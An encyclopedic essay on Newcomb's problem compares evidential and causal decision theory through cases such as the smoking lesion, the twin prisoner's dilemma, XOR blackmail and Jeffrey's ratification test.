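# Newcomb's problem and the dependence between an agent's algorithm and a prediction of it

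## The problem of choosing when the choice has been predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. An agent must pick one of two options after a reliable predictor has forecast her pick and set the payoffs based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Most people would accept either principle without much thought, but the two lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem.

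The problem has since given its name to a wider class of situations. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls a situation Newcomblike if a person's decision correlates with events outside her that her action does not physically cause. For example, someone very like her may also be choosing, or someone may be trying to predict her.

### Two boxes and an earlier forecast

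The agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, the opaque box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, the predictor forecasts her choice, then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing or leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. She knows these rules when she chooses.

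| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original both boxes were opaque. Later writers made the $1,000 visible to make the problem easier to explain, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that this doesn't change its structure. Nozick also gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. The agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor because it has been right about her before and about many other people in this very situation. Writing as a guest in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology and measures people's brains before forecasting.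 Under a further rule, the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to leave her choice to a coin or some other random event.

### Utility and probability

The case for one-boxing needs a little machinery. A utility is a number that measures how far an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act, in the definition that Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act will lead to that outcome. Take a raffle ticket with one chance in ten of winning $50. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the ticket's expected utility is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. Expected utility theory tells the agent to choose the act with the highest such number. (Counting dollars as utility is a convenience. For most people a second million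 would matter less than the first.)

The probabilities in Newcomb's problem are conditional. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A supposing that B is true. Among the cases where B holds, it is the share where A also holds, so P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A conditional probability measures how well one fact indicates another, whatever the reason. For example, the probability that the street is wet is high given that most passers-by have their umbrellas up, even though the umbrellas don't make the street wet.

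### The argument for one box and the argument for two

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who one-box and about people who two-box. Then the expected utilities are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and the agent should leave the $1,000 behind. At 90% accuracy, the figure that Schmidtz and Wright use, the sums come to $900,000 and $101,000, which is still not close.

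The predictor need only be slightly better than chance for one-boxing to have the higher expected utility. If *p* is its accuracy, M is the million and K is the thousand, one-boxing comes out ahead when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)M + K, which rearranges to *p* > (1 + K/M)/2, or 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derives the same threshold for a predictor whose accuracy differs between the two choices, by averaging the two rates. This considerably weakens the common objection that nobody could predict a free choice with near certainty.

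The argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. The predictor has already made its prediction, so the million is either in the box or not. If it is there, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Two-boxing leaves her $1,000 better off in either case, so it dominates one-boxing and she should take both.

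The physicist Mohan Kalelkar, a reader of *Scientific American*, tried to block this by analogy with quantum mechanics, suggesting that perhaps the money is neither present nor absent until someone opens the box. Nozick replied by supposing that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. The agent's problem seems unchanged, and the onlooker can see whether there is a million inside.

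A consistent two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and expects to leave with $1,000, but still thinks it best to take both boxes. Nozick was careful to distinguish this position from the hope of outwitting the predictor, with which it is easily confused. Some of those who wrote in to defend dominance regretted that rational people would end up poorer than irrational ones, but did not change their minds.

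Nozick had found that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. The magazine's readers favored taking one box. Of the first 148 who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist. Lewis would have taken both boxes. Benford (2010), who had published papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken one because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

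### When dominance misleads

Dominance arguments can fail badly. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in either case an evening off is more pleasant than an evening of revision, and that she should therefore take the evening off. She ignores the fact that revising affects whether she passes. Textbooks guard against this mistake by restricting how the decision matrix is drawn. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in an adequate matrix to be independent of the acts.

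Many one-boxers among Nozick's correspondents thought that this settled the matter. The probability that the million is in the box is 99% if the agent one-boxes and 1% if she two-boxes, so the box's contents are not independent of the choice. Redrawing the table with "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" as its columns makes the states independent of the choice, but then neither choice dominates. If the forecast is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If it is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

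Nozick proposed that rule himself in 1969, then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful genetic disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the leaning. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he is going to fall ill. But an academic career would be a sign that S is his father, and baseball a sign that T is, so he takes up baseball to escape the disease. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career changes the probability that S is his father, but it has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concluded that the use of dominance should depend on whether the act *influences* the state, not just on whether it changes someone's estimate of the state.

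He did not think the example alone proved that two-boxing is right. Someone who compares a hard case to a clear one must also explain why the hard one is less clear, without relying on any difference that could change the right answer. He held one-boxers to the same standard, including a correspondent who claimed that the problem was equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly.

### What could make the forecast match the choice

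The predictor's 99% accuracy establishes a statistical dependence between forecast and choice, meaning only that the two vary together. Several quite different arrangements would produce this dependence, and neither the payoffs nor the accuracy determines which one the predictor relies on.

The predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, so her choice cannot cause the prediction unless causes can work backwards in time. One thing causally depends on another if intervening from outside to change the second would change the first. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever number a calculator displays; if someone alters the display, she writes something else. If Newcomb's predictor filled the box after seeing what the agent took, there would be no puzzle and everyone would one-box. A few of Nozick's correspondents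 were ready to consider backward causation, and Newcomb thought he had an awkward case for them. In it, the predictor writes down an integer and leaves it in the box, and the agent wins the million only if the integer is prime. Newcomb's objection was that her choice could not make a number prime. Nozick answered that a believer in backward causation need only say that her choice affects which number the predictor wrote.

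Alternatively, the forecast and the choice might both reflect some trait of the agent. For example, a predictor might have found that carriers of a certain gene nearly always one-box, and so base the forecast on a blood test. The gene would then be a common cause of the money and the choice, much as S's gene would be a common cause of the disease and the academic career. The usual example in the later literature is a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Such a predictor doesn't need to know anything about how the agent reasons.

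The predictor might instead simulate the agent's decision procedure, or model it closely enough to see where her reasoning will end. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be almost sure that the other does too. Neither calculator affects the other, but their outputs are logically dependent because both carry out the same computation, which they may do even if their designs differ. This dependence is weaker, but still present, when one calculator is unreliable (a cosmic ray may strike a circuit, for example). The same is true when a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" to cover both causal and logical dependence.

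A prediction and a choice do not seem to need a shared history in order to match. In Nozick's story of the alien student, the match surely does have a common cause, since the agent's brain, as it was when the predictor examined it, shaped both the forecast and the later choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares move the calculators to different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still match because both calculators compute the same sum.

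Some matches are coincidences. The calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

### Two prisoners who reason alike

A simulation of an agent can be a person as well as a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares open with a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, the other player is the agent's exact psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

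| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gains $1,000 by defecting, so defection dominates. Yet if both follow that argument, they get $1,000 each instead of the $1 million each they would get by rejecting it. In *Can you control the past*, the twins are a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, far apart and receiving identical inputs. Each either sends the other $1 million or takes $1,000 for itself. The payoffs are the same as those in the table, and this version makes it clear that whether each player gets the million depends on the other's choice.

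An agent's four payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma match those in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem". In his version of the dilemma, a prisoner may take a thousand or leave it. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. She gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves *his* thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in the last condition, where she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand.

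Lewis then drops the features of the problem that he considers inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process whose outcome could support one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica of the agent could be flesh and blood, a scale model, or a pattern of beads on an abacus. It could also be a poor copy, since the threshold is only 0.5005. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

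The weak point in the parallel between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma is whether real prisoners are alike enough. Lewis grants that if an agent thinks her partner's choice is barely a guide to her own, expected utility favours defection too and there is no conflict. Schmidtz and Wright, who draw the same parallel, decline to claim that the problems are equivalent. These reservations hardly matter for an exact twin. They also don't undermine Lewis's wider point that people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything still have to deal with prisoner's dilemmas, which he calls "deplorably common in real life". Lewis himself would defect, even against a partner he was certain would decide as he did.

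The twins also show where the two arguments differ. Given that one twin cooperates, the probability that the other does is high. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, because the players are isolated, the probability that the second twin would cooperate *if the first did*, understood causally, is just the probability that the second twin cooperates anyway. Both probabilities are correct, and which one belongs in the calculation depends on what the agent allows to vary when she imagines choosing differently.

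When an agent asks what would happen if she chose otherwise, she has to decide which links between her choice and the rest of the world to hold fixed. She could hold fixed everything that her act cannot affect. The contents of the box and her twin's decision then stay the same whether or not she takes the extra thousand. She could instead let everything vary that her choice would be evidence about. Whether she gets the million then depends on her choice, but by the same rule, the parentage of the man with two possible fathers depends on his. Or she could let only those things vary that run or model her own reasoning, which is roughly what functional decision theory proposes. The twin's decision then varies with hers and the man's parentage stays fixed, but she must imagine her reasoning reaching a conclusion that may be logically impossible for it to reach.

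## Treating a choice as evidence of the forecast

An agent who treats her own choice as a clue to what the predictor forecast is following evidential decision theory (EDT). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where he called the value of an act its desirability. Write V(A) for the desirability of an act A, U for the utility of an outcome, and S1, S2 and so on for the ways the world might be. Then

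V(A) = P(S1 | A) × U(S1 and A) + P(S2 | A) × U(S2 and A) + …

and the agent should perform the act with the highest V. The slogan in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) is "Choose the action with the best news value". She imagines hearing that she has done A and asks how good that news would be.

At 99% accuracy, V comes to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so an EDT agent one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print the first figure as $999,000, but this is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

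The result depends on the gap between *a*, the probability that the opaque box is full given that she takes one box, and *b*, the probability that it is full given that she takes both. Since V(one box) = *a* × 1,000,000 and V(both boxes) = *b* × 1,000,000 + 1,000, one-boxing has the higher value whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001. For a predictor that is equally reliable about both choices, this is the same 50.05% threshold as before. A high overall success rate does not guarantee a large enough gap. If nine people in ten one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everyone is right 90% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so an EDT agent who knows this takes both boxes.

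She can estimate *a* and *b* without knowing how the predictor works. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out, she could watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they see, what they choose and what they get. Her choice is informative because it indicates her decision rule, which the predictor studied before filling the box. The calculation therefore accounts for logical dependence without any special treatment. If the predictor ran a copy of her reasoning, the copy's conclusion and hers will nearly always agree, and *a* will be far above *b*.

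But a coincidence can raise a conditional probability just as much as a shared computation can. Suppose someone knows that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo happen to be the same colour, but not which colour. If she learns that the one in Paris is pink, she can be sure that the one in Tokyo is pink too. If she learns that the one in Paris displays 7336, she can be nearly as sure that the one in Tokyo does too. The formula for V does not distinguish between the displays, which match because of a shared computation, and the colours, which match by accident.

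### The smoking lesion

A common cause can also produce the same numbers. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that carriers always smoke and that nobody else does. Then

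- V(refrain) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- V(smoke) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

and an EDT agent gives up smoking. These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, and that is no accident. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper with the observation that some renaming turns one problem into the other: a one-boxing disposition becomes the absence of the lesion, and a full box becomes survival. EDT uses only the probabilities and utilities, which are the same in both problems, so an EDT agent cannot one-box in one and smoke in the other.

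Yet refraining does her no good, because it doesn't change her arteries. She can expect $11,000 from smoking and $10,000 from refraining if she has the lesion, and $991,000 and $990,000 if she doesn't. Refraining gives her better news about her arteries but costs her $1,000. Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the charge is much easier to accept here than in Newcomb's problem.

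### Evidence the agent already has

Some defenders of EDT answered that the smoker is ignoring evidence. If the lesion works by making people crave cigarettes, she can notice whether she has the craving. Suppose she does, and that 95% of people with the craving carry the lesion. Among them, smokers and those who resist are equally likely to be carriers, so smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059 whether or not she smokes. V(smoke) is 60,000 and V(refrain) is 59,000, so she smokes. Philosophers call the craving a "tickle" and say that it screens off the lesion from the act.

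Not every common cause produces a feeling, so the philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), based his argument on beliefs and desires, which every rational agent has. He argued that a common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Once she knows what those beliefs and desires are, her act is no further evidence about the cause. The later literature calls this knowledge a metatickle. The argument assumes, as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) spells out, that her choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this.

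The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor based its forecast on her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then the gap between *a* and *b* falls below 0.001, and she takes both boxes. Eells thought two-boxing was correct and wanted to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends it. But anyone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing must give up that recommendation if they use this argument to show that EDT permits smoking.

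Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also help people who are only partly rational, such as someone who cannot tell how strong her desires are until she acts. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires an agent to work out all the relevant causal relationships. He argues that the fair comparison is between the best version of each theory.

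The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the harder question of how the agent gets from indecision to this self-knowledge. At first *a* is well above *b*, so one-boxing looks better and she becomes more confident that she will one-box. As her confidence grows, she learns about her own inclinations and the gap between *a* and *b* narrows. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts are equally good and she stops deliberating. She is then almost sure that she will one-box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up two-boxing only if she was close to certain of it from the start.

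In Huttegger's own model, the agent keeps examining her attitudes after the two acts tie. The gap continues to close, and she eventually settles on taking both boxes wherever she began. Huttegger allows that this can fail if she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. That seems a large exception, because a predictor that has scanned her brain or run a copy of her may well know more.

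### Jeffrey's ratification test

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that problems like Newcomb's persuaded Jeffrey that his formula sometimes picks the wrong act, and that Jeffrey added a test in the second edition of his book. The test requires the agent to choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best once she is certain of performing it. To test an act, she supposes that she will certainly perform it, works out how likely the box is to be full, and compares both acts using that one probability.

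| She is certain that she will | Chance that the box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **take both boxes** | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing passes the test, but one-boxing fails because an agent who is certain of one-boxing would do better to switch. By the same reasoning, smoking is ratifiable and refraining isn't, so this repair also gets the smoking lesion right but recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

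Skyrms notes that defining ratifiability also takes causal judgement, which Jeffrey had hoped to do without, because one must first separate the agent's acts from the states she cannot influence. The test does not always single out one act, either. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" that predicts perfectly and rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with a payoff of 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent who is certain she will choose the first believes that the demon has already predicted it, so she sees nothing to gain by switching to the better-paid one. Other problems have no ratifiable act, which causes trouble for causal decision theory too.

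### A world of EDT agents

Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they think the smoking lesion is an unfair test of it. If everyone in the agent's world followed EDT, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking would not be correlated with cancer. Her statistics can be accurate only if the people around her decide in some other way, she doesn't realise this, and she doesn't know what she herself wants. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

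In a population of EDT agents facing Newcomb's problem, everyone one-boxes and finds the million, so there are no records of what happens to two-boxers. An agent in this population may still be confident that the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing, but her confidence has to come from what she knows about how the predictor works.

### Acts that the agent is sure she won't perform

If an agent is certain that she won't do A, V(A) is undefined, because calculating P(S | A) means dividing by P(A), which is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, writing in 1977. Suppose an agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and is certain that she will take the $1. She cannot evaluate taking the $100, so she leaves it out of the comparison and takes the $1. Her belief comes true only because she held it. An EDT agent with extreme enough beliefs about herself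 could end up doing anything.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is normal in a deterministic world. Given a sufficiently accurate description of such a world, every act has probability zero except the one the agent will perform.

The standard defence is that nobody should be *completely* certain what she will do, because a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares turned this defence into another problem for EDT. In their case, there is a tiny chance that a ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that, without a ray, she would take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had struck her, so under EDT the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, while the $1 is worth about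 $1. She takes the $1, and her belief about herself is again correct.

This happens only if she is extremely sure beforehand that she will take the $1. V favours the $1 only if the probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, is above roughly 10%. If rays strike one person in a billion, the chance that she takes the $100 without being struck has to be below about nine in a billion. An agent with ordinary doubts about her own behaviour therefore takes the $100. The cosmic ray case shows that an EDT agent who has somehow come to expect that she will choose badly will do so, because V then favours the $1, but it doesn't show that EDT agents will generally choose badly.

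### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail needs no strange beliefs of this kind. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A rumour has reached the agent that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, greedy but strictly honest, finds out whether the rumour is true. It also forecasts whether she would pay it $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

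- the house has no termites, and she will pay
- the house has termites, and she will not pay

The letter explains the whole procedure. If the predictor never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| **She would refuse** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

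Suppose the letter arrives. Given that she pays, she has no termites, so V(pay) is −1,000. Given that she refuses, she has termites, so V(refuse) is −1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays.

But the termites were there, or not, before the predictor wrote anything, and they are just as likely in the top row of the table as in the bottom one. Whether she is a payer or a refuser affects only which of the two situations brings her a letter. If *p* is the chance of termites, the average losses are

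- payers: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000
- refusers: *p* × 1,000,000

and being a payer costs an extra (1 − *p*) × 1,000. With *p* at 1%, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. The numbers are much worse in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, where the agent is an AI system that trades shares. It sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict it asks for $100 million. Payers lose an average of $100.2 million in this version and refusers lose $0.6 million.

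A fallible predictor can run the same scheme. If it is 99% accurate and *p* is 1%, a refuser who receives the letter has a 50% chance of having termites, while a payer who receives it has about a 0.01% chance, so an EDT agent still pays.

The tickle defence doesn't seem to help her. Before the letter arrives, paying and termites are uncorrelated. They become correlated only among people who hold the letter, because of how the predictor chose its recipients. The correlation therefore has no hidden common cause, such as a craving, that she could notice in herself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, which is right as long as the forecast matches what she actually does and not merely what her desires would suggest.

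They also say that ratification can't help her, but that depends on the version of ratification. On Skyrms's definition, an agent who is certain of paying is also certain that she has no termites. Holding that fixed, she would do better to keep her $1,000, so paying is not ratifiable. Refusing is ratifiable because an agent who is certain of refusing expects termites and would only lose another $1,000 by paying. An agent who adopts this test therefore correctly refuses to pay, but she also has to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

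Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case with no predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which matches the coin 90% of the time (red for tails, green for heads). If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means that torture is 90% likely. If he pays, the light he sees might be a rigged one, so the probability is somewhat lower. An EDT agent who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, spending a dollar to make his evidence less reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed question about how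 to form beliefs when one doesn't know which round it is. On one view, the probability of torture is no lower if John pays.

### What defenders of EDT say

In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Arif Ahmed argues that people make better decisions by considering what their choices reveal rather than what they cause. Lewis had said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed answers that this could mean several things, some of which are true of every standard theory. He prefers to take it to mean that a theory recommends tampering with one's own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. An EDT agent has no reason to take such a pill, since taking it is not evidence that anything else is going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about the pill but still think that John is foolish to pay.

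Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, claims to have a case where followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of causal decision theory despite having the same opportunities. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could stand for any of four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well in all of them.

Neither reply removes the loss in XOR blackmail. A defender can point out, though, that among people who receive the letter, payers end up $999,000 better off than refusers. Refusers do better only when the comparison also includes people who never received a letter. The disagreement is partly about which comparison should matter to someone who has just opened the envelope.

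An evidentialist who prefers the wider comparison can apply EDT to policies instead of acts. Before any letter arrives, she asks how good it would be to learn that she has a policy of paying, or one of refusing. Neither piece of news changes the chance of termites, so the policies have the average losses worked out above, and she chooses to refuse. She would even pay up to (1 − *p*) × $1,000 at that point to bind herself to refusing. She can still one-box in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a version in which EDT favours one-boxing whether the agent evaluates it as an act or as a policy, while causal decision theory can favour two-boxing even in advance.

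However, choosing policies does not solve the smoking lesion problem, because a policy of smoking is as much evidence of the lesion as smoking itself. Choosing policies also requires an agent who has received the letter to set aside what she learned from it about her own house, which is odd if she believes she should act on her evidence.

### Not knowing what one will decide

An agent's choice can be evidence about the forecast even if she knows her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and knows that the predictor applied the same rule to the same inputs. Eells's argument implies that her choice gives her no further evidence once she knows all this, but she still has to work out what the rule recommends. Until she does, she is like someone who knows that two calculators are both adding 6288 and 1048 but hasn't done the sum herself. She could learn what one calculator shows by looking at the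 other. In the same way, one-boxing is still excellent evidence that the box is full, and an EDT agent can one-box for that reason.

Once an agent has calculated her algorithm's output and is certain of it, the act she won't perform has probability zero and she can no longer evaluate it. So EDT handles logical dependence only for an agent who doesn't yet know that output. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2017 that they had no formal definition of conditional probability that worked when the condition was a false statement about a function's output.

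## Treating the forecast as fixed and choosing by causal effects

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed it in the late 1970s, largely because EDT seemed to give the wrong advice in cases like the smoking lesion. The correction is to one term. Where EDT weights each outcome by P(S | A), the probability of a state S given the act A, CDT uses the probability that S would hold if something outside the situation made her do A:

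C(A) = P(S1 | do(A)) × U(S1 and A) + P(S2 | do(A)) × U(S2 and A) + …

The main versions of CDT differ over how to work out P(S | do(A)).

Gibbard and Harper used the probability of a counterfactual, "if she did A, S would be the case". In their example, King David wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears a revolt. He has read that kings who act unjustly often face successful revolts, though not because of the injustice. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly, and they also have a sneaky bearing that gets them overthrown. Charisma comes from genes and early childhood, so David can't change his. The probability of a revolt given that he sends for Bathsheba is high, but a revolt would be no more likely if he sent for her than if he didn't. Ethics aside, he should abstain under EDT and send for her under CDT.

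Lewis instead had the agent list hypotheses about what depends causally on what. Newcomb's problem needs only two, that the box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. She works out how well each act would turn out under each hypothesis and weights each result by the probability of that hypothesis. Lewis insisted that these probabilities be unconditional. If they were conditional on the act, her choice would again count as evidence about the box.

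The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do(A) notation, represents a situation as a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that one intervenes on a variable by deleting its equation and putting the chosen value wherever the variable appears in the others. In the smoking lesion problem, the equation for the lesion doesn't include smoking, so making someone smoke doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

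All three versions aim to ensure that if a state does not causally depend on the act, the probability used for it in the calculation does not vary with the act either. For such a state, P(S | do(A)) = P(S). Spohn (2012) states this aim in general terms in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*.

### An extra $1,000 at every probability

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box do not causally depend on the choice. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full. Then

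- C(one box) = *q* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 1,000,000*q*
- C(both boxes) = *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

and two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every *q* from 0 to 1. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation.

A CDT agent doesn't need a settled value for *q*, either. As she leans towards two-boxing, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it, so *q* falls, but the difference in expected utility between the two acts stays the same. In some other problems, such as Death in Damascus, a change in the agent's expectations can reverse CDT's recommendation.

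The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. If *q* is now the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q* and defecting is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so both twins defect.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the dilemma a more ordinary setting, with two embezzlers who are alike but not copies. Alice and Sue have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1 million. Each then discovers that she can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Alice has some reason to treat her own choice as a sign of Sue's, and even a weak correlation is enough for EDT to favour cooperation, which here means leaving the payment in place. If she starts out with no idea how such people behave, her own decision is considerable evidence about them. On one standard way of modelling her beliefs, EDT favours cooperation unless she already has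 evidence equivalent to about 1,000 earlier decisions, split evenly between cooperating and defecting.

Neal thinks Alice should defect. If embezzlers from a single population are paired at random, the defectors end up $1,000 richer on average than the cooperators. Cooperators may do better if the pairs come from separate groups, some more cooperative than others, but Neal replies that Alice can't control which group she belongs to. Exact twins are an extreme case of such grouping, since each pair is its own group and a cooperator always has a cooperative partner.

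### The link that an intervention cuts

A causal diagram of Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's brain, character and habits of reasoning at the time the predictor examines her. Arrows run from this state to both the forecast and her act, and another runs from the forecast to the contents of the box. The act and the contents determine her payoff.

The intervention do(A) deletes the arrow from her state to her act and leaves the others in place, so her state still causes the forecast, and the forecast still determines what is in the box. But her act is no longer evidence of her state, and therefore no longer evidence of the forecast. A spectator who sees her reach for one box should conclude that it is probably full. Under CDT, she cannot reason about herself this way while she is choosing.

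The best argument for cutting the links between an action and its usual causes is that the agent chooses the action herself. Spohn describes Pearl's idea as one in which an observer gains the power to set a variable, and her decision then replaces that variable's usual causes. If she is deciding whether to smoke, she needs to know what smoking would do to her, which researchers ordinarily find out by randomly assigning people to smoke or not. Random assignment breaks the connection between the lesion and smoking, just as do(A) does in a causal model. In Neal's version of the smoking lesion story, researchers run this trial and find no difference in cancer rates. The higher cancer rate among smokers outside the trial then seems to give her no reason to avoid smoking.

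Neal adds an argument about paying for information. Suppose the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, without causing a craving that would reveal it, and an EDT agent can buy a test for it. Without the test she gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Once she has the result, smoking is no longer evidence about the lesion, so she smokes either way. It therefore seems that she would pay a small fee for a result that doesn't affect what she does next. A CDT agent smokes without paying for the test. Ahmed replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, because her act is evidence of the box's contents only beforehand. This reply is consistent, but paying the fee still looks odd.

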